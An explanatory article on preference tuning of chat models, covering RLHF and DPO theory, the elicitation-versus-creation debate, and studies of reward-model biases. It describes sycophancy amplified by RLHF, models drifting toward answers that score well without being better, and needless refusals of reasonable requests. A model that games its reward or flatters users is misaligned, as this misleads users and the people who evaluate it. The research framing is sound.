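# Preference tuning of chat models: gains in capability and changes in style

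## What preference tuning is and what it might change

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, each labelled to show which answer is better. The standard recipe goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an experiment in which the AI company OpenAI tuned the language model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 hired raters. The tuned models, called InstructGPT, came in three sizes. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

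A model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters can hardly have stored more knowledge, so raters must have preferred InstructGPT for some other reason. InstructGPT attempted the user's task more often and kept better to explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. In tasks like summarization, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But about 57% of the requests called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where there is usually no correct answer to check. Part of the gap also arose because GPT-3 did not respond to the text as a request. At equal size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with a few worked examples. The preference result therefore doesn't show whether the tuned model had become more able, more dependable or just more pleasant to read.

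### From base model to chat model

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of internet text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, John McCain and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base, replies in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. The later training made the model treat the words as a question and stop after answering. It did not need to supply Bush's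 name, which the base model's output already contained.

GPT-3 behaved in much the same way. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options instead of an answer. InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 did answer the question on about half of its attempts, so it had the ability, but a user could not rely on it to answer.

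Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but developers apply it only to the answer, not to the user's words. InstructGPT's examples covered about 13,000 prompts.

The next step is to collect paired judgements because, according to Lambert, people and AI models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Two raters agreed on a pair about 73% of the time.

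Raters cannot judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model to their choices. This is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons, connects the scores with the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

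Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the difference r_A − r_B into a predicted probability that a rater will choose A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is σ(1), or about 0.73. A difference of 3 would give about 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 would give 0.73 again, because only the difference matters. During training, each pair adds a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

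The formula does not take truth into account, so two wrong answers are as valid a training pair as two right ones. A high score means only that raters tend to like answers of that sort, for whatever reason. Reward models also predict raters' choices imperfectly. In the InstructGPT experiment, they predicted the choices of raters from outside their training group about 70% of the time, close to the rate at which raters agreed with one another.

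In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) the chat model then writes answers to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them in InstructGPT's case. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity that the algorithm tries to raise is not the bare score but

r(answer) − β log [π(answer) / π_SFT(answer)]

where π is the probability that the current model gives to the answer and π_SFT the probability that the model gave it before this stage. The second term is a charge for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets how steep the charge is. Without it the model could move towards answers that score well and are not good, since the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pre-training text into this stage to limit a loss of accuracy on some academic tests.

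Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It defines the score of an answer as β log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)], where π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and uses that score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on the pairs then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed collection of pairs, whereas RLHF scores new answers as the model changes. DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run, and many open chat models have used it.

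In the newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the rater. It checks each answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs whose correct outputs are known. The model samples several answers to each problem, training makes the correct ones more probable, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems.

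### Style and capability

Style here means the features of an answer that can change while its claims stay the same, including length, headings, lists, tone and degree of confidence. Capability means success on tasks whose answers someone can check independently of how the model presents them.

Lambert prints two explanations of reinforcement learning from human feedback that differ almost entirely in style. One comes from a version of Tülu 3 70B trained with SFT only, and the other from a version trained with DPO after SFT. The SFT version writes four paragraphs of prose. The DPO version gives similar information at greater length, with numbered lists, bold labels and separate headings for applications and challenges. The comparison covers only one prompt, which gives a model little opportunity to be right or wrong.

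In other cases, it is harder to separate style from capability. A little hedging changes only the tone of an answer, but too much can leave the question unanswered. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. They suspect that raters rewarded such hedging because the rating instructions told them to value humility.

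Written-out reasoning is the hardest change to classify as either style or capability. Writing steps such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10 before giving a total changes the layout of an answer, but it also raises accuracy, because a language model produces each token based on the text so far and can use the written steps to compute the next ones. According to Lambert, heavy reinforcement learning often lengthens a model's answers, and the added length goes with better results on the tasks. Early RLHF also lengthened answers, with slight gains in raters' preference. The two cases can be told apart by checking the answers but not by counting words, so a change of form should count as a gain in capability when it raises the number of correct answers.

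### Three candidate answers

Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences, with a smaller improvement in capability. He rejects the view of early critics, who dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer". If preference tuning changed only presentation, raters should like the tuned model better, but its score on tasks with checkable answers should stay the same.

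A second view, elicitation, is that tuning makes a model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) interpreted InstructGPT this way, arguing that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found difficult to bring out through prompts. The argument is that tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, so it had little room to teach anything new. The published figures support the compute claim, at 60 petaflop/s-days for tuning the largest InstructGPT model and 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. A stronger version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that knowledge and skill come almost entirely from pre-training and that later training mainly selects a format.

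Elicitation can still produce large gains. Lambert compares a base model to the chassis of a racing car: a good team can greatly improve the car over a season without replacing the chassis. The Allen Institute's small model OLMoE rose from an average of 35 to 48 on popular benchmarks between two releases, with most of its pre-training unchanged. But the budget argument has weakened since 2022. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 5% as much computing time for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and the share has grown in newer models. Lambert now expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter post-training. Most of that growth is in training with correctness checks, though, so it affects the argument about post-training as a whole more than the argument about training on preference pairs.

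The remaining possibility is capability creation, in which a model becomes able to do something it could not do before in any practical number of attempts. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate creation from elicitation using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Training elicits capabilities when it shifts probability within this set and creates them when it enlarges the set. The definition includes "practically" because a language model gives some tiny probability to many sequences of tokens, so few outputs are mathematically impossible.

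Under this definition, a better score does not by itself show that training created anything. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and after tuning it succeeds on 80%. A test that allows one attempt per problem would show a large improvement. Yet with 100 independent attempts, the base model would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one correct solution. (Researchers call this measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.) Li and Liu classify such a case as amplifying a rare success. They reserve the term "creation" for gains such as solutions that depend on a long run of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling does not complete.

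The boundary is not sharp, as Li and Liu acknowledge, because it depends on the base model, the sampling method and the budget considered practical. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is accessible to a laboratory but not to a user. Under their definition, the type of training also does not determine which side of the boundary a change falls on. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can teach a weaker model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a large penalty for drift may only amplify behaviour the model already had. One objection is that reinforcement learning has found strategies no human demonstrated. Li and Liu reply that these strategies came from the search, tools or new information that accompanied the reward.

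### Where the judgements come from

The same preference-tuning method can use judgements from different sources. A developer can run DPO on pairs that a person or a language model has labelled, or on pairs in which a program found one answer correct and the other wrong. The model learns something about correctness from the last kind, even though the method is preference tuning.

To reduce costs, developers have turned to LLM judges, language models that replace human raters. Lambert estimates that a single human judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Human labels are noisy but not strongly biased in one direction, while a model's labels are consistent but have systematic biases, including one towards the model's own answers. Some developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert reprints one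 for a request to suggest artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria include naming exactly five artifacts, which can be checked, and using engaging language, which is a matter of taste, and both contribute to the same reward.

Current chat models combine these methods. Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, preference tuning on about a million pairs, and then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training used both correctness checks and preference-based reward models. A finished model's score is therefore poor evidence about preference tuning alone. A fair test keeps the rest of the training the same. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against plain GPT-3, but that result reflects both SFT and preference tuning. Against a model of the same size trained with SFT alone, it won about 73%.

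## What the theory says preference training can and cannot do

Mathematics can narrow down why raters prefer tuned models. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which gives the probability of every possible answer after ideal training. Real training only approximates it.

### The objective and its solution

For one prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, q(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward for that answer. The aim is to choose q so as to maximize

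Σ q(y) R(y) − β KL(q ‖ p₀), where KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p₀(y)]

and both sums run over all possible answers. The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is zero if the two give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model seldom gave. As before, β is the price of moving away from the starting model, which is usually the product of SFT and already writes fluently and follows instructions. The objective is the same for RLHF and RLVR, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, and only the source of the reward differs.

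To find the solution, suppose that a developer could set the probability of each answer directly. Moving a sliver of probability from answer b to answer a changes the objective at the rate

[R(a) − β log (q(a)/p₀(a))] − [R(b) − β log (q(b)/p₀(b))]

If this rate is not zero, a small move in one direction or the other improves the objective. At the best distribution, therefore, R(y) − β log [q(y)/p₀(y)] must have the same value for every answer. Solving for q(y) gives

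q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all answers and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. There is only one such optimum. Any other distribution falls short of it by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimum, according to a derivation in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026).

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

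q(a)/q(b) = [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] · exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

When the rewards come from the Bradley–Terry model and β = 1, training multiplies the starting odds of a against b by the odds that a rater prefers a to b. If raters choose a 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, the factor is about 2.7. Halving β squares the factor to about 7.4, so a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model exaggerates the raters' preference.

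The score that DPO uses comes from the same solution. Solving it for the reward gives β log [q(y)/p₀(y)] plus a constant, which is the same for all answers to a prompt and so cancels when they are compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, as two ways to optimize the same objective.

### Why the solution only reweights answers

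The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original odds relative to each other, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. A rare answer can become common, but only if its reward is much higher than those of other answers. For example, an answer that the starting model gives once in a thousand attempts needs a reward 6.2β higher to become as likely as one that it gives half the time.

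The reweighting can be done without training. In one experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximated the optimum by drawing 8,192 answers to each prompt from the starting model and weighting them by their exponentiated rewards. Some answers became far more probable, but the procedure could not add new ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and 25% of its answers are polished while the rest are plain. Suppose also that β = 1 and that polished answers get a reward of 2 and plain ones get 0, whether or not they are correct. A rater with these preferences would choose a polished answer over a plain one 88% of the time. Each polished answer has a weight of e², or 7.39, and each plain answer has a weight of 1, so Z is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 7.39, or about 2.60.

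| Answer | Starting model | Reward of 2 for polish | Reward of 2 for polish and 1 for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 30.0% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| Correct, polished | 10.0% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
| Wrong, plain | 45.0% | 17.3% | 10.3% |
| Wrong, polished | 15.0% | 42.7% | 25.3% |
| All correct answers | 40.0% | 40.0% | 64.4% |
| All polished answers | 25.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% |

Rewarding polish alone raises the share of polished answers from 25% to 71% and leaves accuracy at 40%. Accuracy stays the same because a quarter of both the correct and the wrong answers were polished at the start, so the reward favors neither group. The same rater would still prefer the tuned model's answer to the starting model's in about 68% of comparisons. A win rate of this size therefore does not require any gain in accuracy, and it is not far below the 73% that InstructGPT achieved against a model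 trained with SFT alone.

The KL penalty explains why training stops at 71% polished answers. A model that gave only polished answers would get the full reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.39, for a total of 0.61. The optimal model, at 71%, gets a reward of 1.42 and a penalty of 0.47, for a total of 0.95.

Adding a reward of 1 for correctness raises accuracy to 64%, although the model gives no new answers. This is elicitation, and preference training achieved it because the reward partly tracked correctness.

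Suppose instead that polished answers from the starting model are more likely to be wrong than unpolished ones. The probabilities, in the order of the table's first four rows, are now 0.35, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.20. Accuracy is still 40% and 25% of answers are still polished, but only one in eight correct answers is polished, compared with one in three wrong ones. Rewarding polish alone now cuts accuracy to about 28%, and an extra reward of about 0.55 for correctness is needed just to bring it back to 40%.

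Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule behind these results. At the optimum, the change in the average level of any behaviour equals its covariance with the weight exp(R/β) among the starting model's answers, divided by Z. For accuracy, this works out as

change = (share correct) × (share wrong) × (average weight of correct answers − average weight of wrong answers) / Z

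In the last example, correct answers have an average weight of 1.80 and wrong ones 3.13, so the change in accuracy is 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.80 − 3.13) / 2.60, or −0.12. Accuracy can fall even when the rater doesn't prefer wrong answers, if something the rater likes is more common in wrong answers than in correct ones.

The same reward can improve a model under light training and damage it under heavy training if it measures something besides quality. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that if the reward equals true quality, the optimum never has lower average quality than the starting model. He then gives an example in which the reward mixes quality with an irrelevant feature. The starting model gives two answers 49% of the time each, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a third answer 2% of the time, with a quality of 0.4. The third answer is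 strong in the irrelevant feature, so its reward is 0.64, just above the best answer's 0.62. Average quality starts at 0.74. With β at 0.1, it rises to 0.82 as probability moves from the 0.6-quality answer to the 0.9-quality one. With β at 0.005, it drops to 0.55, because even a tiny lead in reward is enough to make the rare third answer the most common.

### Accessible support and its four regimes

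Li and Liu use the exact solution to decide whether a gain counts as elicitation or creation. They picture a model's possible behaviours as a landscape with basins, tails and barriers. The basins and tails make up the accessible support, the part within practical reach. They distinguish four training regimes by where the desired behaviour lies.

A behaviour is in a basin if the model already produces it under ordinary sampling. Training makes the behaviour more consistent, and SFT and preference tuning may have much the same effect. Li and Liu place much instruction following, format control and stylistic change in this regime, which they call demonstration-covered elicitation.

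Tail reweighting makes behaviours more common that the model rarely shows in a single attempt but does show over many. A benchmark score can jump in this regime because the rare answer overtakes the common one once its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of the starting odds against it. Reinforcement learning may beat ordinary SFT in such cases simply because the human-written examples did not include the rare successes. Li and Liu therefore recommend comparing it with SFT on successes that a checker selected from many samples.

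Barrier-crossing discovery concerns behaviour that depends on a run of unlikely steps. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. The whole solution has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so no realistic number of complete attempts would find it. If each step were checked before the model went on, about ten tries per step, or 200 in all, would be enough. According to Li and Liu, step-by-step feedback, tools and stored partial solutions can all help a model cross such a barrier.

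The last regime covers unsupported behaviour, to which the starting model gives zero probability. The formula multiplies that probability, so the result is still zero, and progress requires new data, tools or a different model.

Li and Liu's scheme makes clear what evidence a claim of creation needs, but they offer no single way to measure accessible support. The scheme implies that most gains from preference tuning should fall in the first two regimes, because a judgement about a finished answer does not in itself help a model find a better one.

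### Does real training obey the formula?

Language models compute probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, so nearly every answer has some probability and the formula allows training to promote it. For example, if a correct answer has a probability of one in a trillion and β is 0.03, a reward of 1 for correctness would make that answer more likely than all the wrong answers together. But the exact solution assumes that the reward of every answer takes effect, whereas a training algorithm receives rewards only for the answers it samples. Ten million samples would have about one chance in 100,000 of including this one. In practice, therefore, sampling limits what training can reach.

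Real training also falls short of the optimum in ways that affect capability. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates the solution only if it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the exact solution raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. The chance of at least one success in any number of attempts therefore cannot fall. But when they compared models before and after RLVR on large numbers of attempts, the problems that only the original model solved outnumbered those that only the trained model solved. This is probably because training reinforces the correct answers that appear in its samples, and since probabilities must add up to 1, correct answers that do not appear can become less likely. The formula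 therefore does not guarantee that a trained model keeps its abilities, nor does it set a firm limit on what the model can learn.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, but in a neural network all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one prompt can change the answers to others. A model that learns to write out its steps on arithmetic problems may start to do so on physics problems too, and solve some that it almost never solved before. This is the most serious gap in the reweighting argument, because a reward on one prompt could in principle make up for a lack of successful samples on another.

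Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study such sharing in a simplified model where all prompts share one set of weights. Each prompt has a single correct answer, a sequence of N tokens with k options at each position. They prove that training can make the correct answer nearly certain, even on unseen prompts, as long as the base model gives it a reasonable probability α. The number of reward checks needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. On prompts where the base model does no better than chance, α is k⁻ᴺ, and in the worst case the number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the answer. They also prove that no other method with the same base model and the same final-answer checks can do much better in that worst case. If a checker instead assesses each token as the model writes it, the number of checks grows with N × k. For 20 tokens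 with ten options each, this reduces the factor from 10²⁰ to 200.

They then ran a simulation with 32 kinds of prompt. The base model gave the correct answer a probability below 10⁻¹² on four of them. Training on final answers did not improve any of the four, while step-by-step rewards raised their average. This supports Li and Liu's view that models need feedback on intermediate steps to cross a barrier. However, the proofs assume a linear model with fixed features and perfectly accurate checks. The bound is also a worst case, so training on easy prompts may still help with hard prompts that resemble them, as hard prompts often do in practice. A reward model gives graded scores, which might lead a model to a good answer by rewarding partial successes, or to one that is merely attractive.

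Developers often train in several rounds, starting each round from the model tuned in the previous one. If the reward and β stay the same, two exact rounds have the same result as one round with β halved, so the outcome is still a reweighting of the original model. In the example where polish goes with error, a second round of rewarding polish would lower accuracy further, from 28% to 21%. In practice, repetition can add new samples. An answer too rare to appear in the first round may appear in the second if the first round made it or its early steps more likely. But repetition does not guarantee a net gain in reach. Wu and colleagues' main test case was ProRL, a training method that periodically resets the reference model, and it too lost more problems than it gained.

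Some methods drop the KL penalty and maximize only the average reward. Any model that gives only top-scoring answers is then optimal, however little it resembles the starting model. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward itself pushes a model to settle on a few answers, and the KL penalty only counteracts this. Models trained without the penalty might therefore drift far from the starting model.

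In experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning drifted surprisingly little. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as it improved, whereas SFT reached similar performance on the new tasks but eroded older abilities. How much a model forgot depended closely on its KL divergence from the starting model on the new task. To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that learn from the model's own samples with methods that learn from fixed data, with and without penalties for bad answers. They found that learning from its own samples kept the model close to the start. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion and found that even SFT causes much less forgetting if developers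 keep refreshing its examples with the current model's output.

These experiments used task success as the reward, not raters' approval, so they are only indirect evidence about preference tuning. They suggest that where the training answers come from matters more than the penalty. RLHF trains on the model's own answers and should therefore tend to keep the model near its starting point. If a stronger model wrote DPO's fixed pairs, they may contain solutions that the model being trained would not have found by itself.

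### What only experiments can decide

According to the same formula, preference training can improve accuracy or change only style, depending on how the reward relates to correctness among the answers that the starting model already gives. Researchers can estimate this relation before training by sampling answers, scoring them with the reward and checking whether they are correct. Shapira and colleagues did this for agreement with users' false beliefs. The difference in reward between answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user predicted whether the model shifted towards agreeing or correcting.

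The theory cannot determine how strongly raters reward correctness when it competes with polish, how often the two occur together in a model's answers, or how much learning carries over from one prompt to another. These are facts about people and models that have to be measured. Any claim that preference training creates new capabilities depends largely on how much learning carries over.

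## What human raters and automatic judges reward

Before anyone trains a chat model, researchers can show people, reward models and LLM judges answers with known faults. They can then measure how strongly the judgements reward correctness and how strongly they reward other qualities.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers rate 900 texts, most of them from language models, on a scale from 1 to 5, using any criteria they liked. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, and a regression estimated how much each kind lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's material also lowered it, but far less.

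The regression included only the errors that workers had noticed. To see how many they missed, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer in different tones, then checked 300 of the answers themselves. Excluding refusals, they found factual errors in 20.3% of answers in the models' ordinary tone, while crowd workers reported them in 4.3%. The figures were 24.6% and 2.2% for an assertive tone, and 12.5% and 7.1% for a cautious one. Crowd workers therefore reported the most errors in the cautious answers, which by the researchers' count contained the fewest. The 300 answers were divided among five tones, so each of the researchers' figures rests on about 60 answers and could be off by ten points. This leaves the effect of tone on error rates uncertain, but the crowd workers clearly missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

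Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence because good answers may tend to sound confident. The cautious instruction also made models refuse 24% of requests instead of 3.5%, which would lower their ratings regardless of what raters think of caution.

Recent reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, four of which were at or near the top of the field, on questions with known answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer without changing the answer itself. All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was added to the right answer, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. In these cases the hedge led the models to choose a plain wrong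 answer over a hedged right one, whereas a user could reasonably prefer a plain answer if both were right.

### Length

Length is harder to judge than tone because a longer answer may contain more information. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where they used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Raters preferred the RLHF summaries to those of models trained with SFT alone, but the RLHF summaries were also longer. For the largest model (6.7 billion parameters), length explained about a third of the gap. After a correction for length, raters still preferred that model's summaries about 65% of the time over those written by Reddit users, roughly five points less than without the correction.

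Corrections for length usually rely on a fitted curve. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human and AI feedback, uses a regression to relate the ratio of two answers' lengths to the chance that one of them wins, then estimates that chance for answers of equal length. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the curve fits. The correction also removes any advantage an answer gained by using its extra words well. Some of the advantage in the Reddit experiment probably came from this, since the RLHF summaries improved most in their coverage of the post's important information.

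Raters' instructions also affect what they reward. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked raters to treat each summary's length as its budget and to choose the summary that used its budget better. Under these instructions, length had no significant effect on their judgements.

Early reward models relied on length more than human raters appear to have. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained chat models with RLHF on three datasets and measured how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band, where any gain must come from something other than length. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human-labelled answers, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so features other than length explained 2%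 of the gain. Those features explained 27% of the gain on a set of conversations with machine-made labels and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, labelled by users' votes.

The WebGPT figure is somewhat uncertain because the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, leaving few answers of similar length to compare. When Singhal and colleagues kept the trained model closer to the starting model, the share of the gain rose to only 15%. They also balanced the WebGPT pairs so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. A reward model trained on the balanced pairs predicted raters' choices 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than chance.

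Developers have since tried to remove the bias towards length, and some have overcorrected. For each of a set of grade-school maths problems, Fein and colleagues collected a correct solution of about 170 words and a wrong one of about 180, then had a language model pad the correct one to about 480. None of the five reward models they tested chose the correct solution equally often in both forms, as a model unaffected by length would. An older model did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions but usually chose the padded correct solution over the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this bias, were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was padded.

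A bias in a reward model can be easy to detect and still have little effect on the accuracy of the answers it selects. Fein and colleagues removed the part of each reward model's internal representation that tracked length, then used the models to pick the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem. The average accuracy of the chosen solutions rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Before the removal, reward and length were only weakly correlated among solutions to the same problem, at about 0.08.

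### Changing the style and keeping the content

In ordinary answers, length, layout and quality vary together. The strongest way to separate them is to edit an answer so that only one changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, for instance by turning prose into a list. Rewriting can leave other traces, such as the rewriter's favourite phrases, so they had the list rewritten back into prose and compared the two rewrites, which both carried those traces. Four reward models scored each pair, and three LLM judges and three people chose between the versions. If the content is the same, a consistent preference for one version must come from the feature.

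Reward models favoured the version of a response with more of a given feature (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) in more than 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39% of cases. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between a feature and the choice was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so on average people slightly disliked the features that the model rewarded.

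Lists were the exception, as human majorities disagreed with the reward models in only about 15% of pairs. The reward models preferred the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs. In a sample of their training data, raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one. Raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in the equivalent comparison, a slight preference that the reward models apparently learned and exaggerated.

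These results are consistent with the earlier finding that raters prefer longer answers. In ordinary use, longer answers often contain more information, but the words added here were mostly padding, and people seem to be better than reward models at distinguishing padding from added information.

Some of the edits also change the content. In a sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and an effect on cortisol, a stress hormone. A vague rewrite makes different and weaker claims than the original. The figures for lists and jargon are therefore the best evidence about style alone.

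### Keeping the style and changing the facts

The complementary test is to insert an error and leave the style unchanged. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combує both tests in one benchmark of about 1,300 prompts. In one example, the correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong answer differs only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

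For each prompt, Liu and colleagues prepared a correct and a wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. This gives nine possible comparisons. In three of them the two answers share a style, and the benchmark calls these normal. In three easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in three hard ones the wrong answer has it. Guessing would score 50% on each kind. These are the results for four of the nearly 40 reward models:

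| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average score. It picked the correct answer about three times in four when the styles matched, so it did respond to correctness. But when the wrong answer was more elaborate, it picked the wrong answer slightly more than half the time. SOLAR was biased toward plainer answers and did best when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

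Accuracy also varied by subject. The Skywork model averaged 95.7% on safety, where it had to tell a proper refusal from a harmful answer or a helpful answer from a needless refusal. It averaged 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code. On hard comparisons in those two subjects it fell to 28.4% and 30.7%, so it preferred the wrong answer in most cases. These errors matter for capability because maths and code are the subjects in which rewarding correct answers could most plainly improve a model.

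The maths and code pairs are less controlled than the pair about the cat. Liu and colleagues sampled many solutions from GPT-4o and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed, so the two may differ in their whole line of reasoning. The scores date from 2024, and the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested have different length biases. Some of these models would probably do better on the hard comparisons.

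### Attempts to correct reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by retraining them on extra pairs they had created, in which the rejected answer had more of the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the improvement on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the retrained models rewarded lists less than people did.

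In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer (2026) argue that removing one bias can push training towards another. A chat model that can no longer raise its reward through length may raise it through another feature that tends to accompany length. They prove that a successful repair, a substitution and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores on a fixed set of test answers. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the answers a chat model writes after training on the repaired reward and track several biases at once. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 30 published repair methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show success.

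Most methods also need someone to identify the bias first. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), methods that edit a finished reward model apply a fixed correction to a bias chosen in advance, while the others require new data and retraining. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead describes a way to search for biases. The method found six candidate biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B. Retraining on data built from such biases improved scores on two bias benchmarks for all three reward models tested, with little loss of general accuracy.

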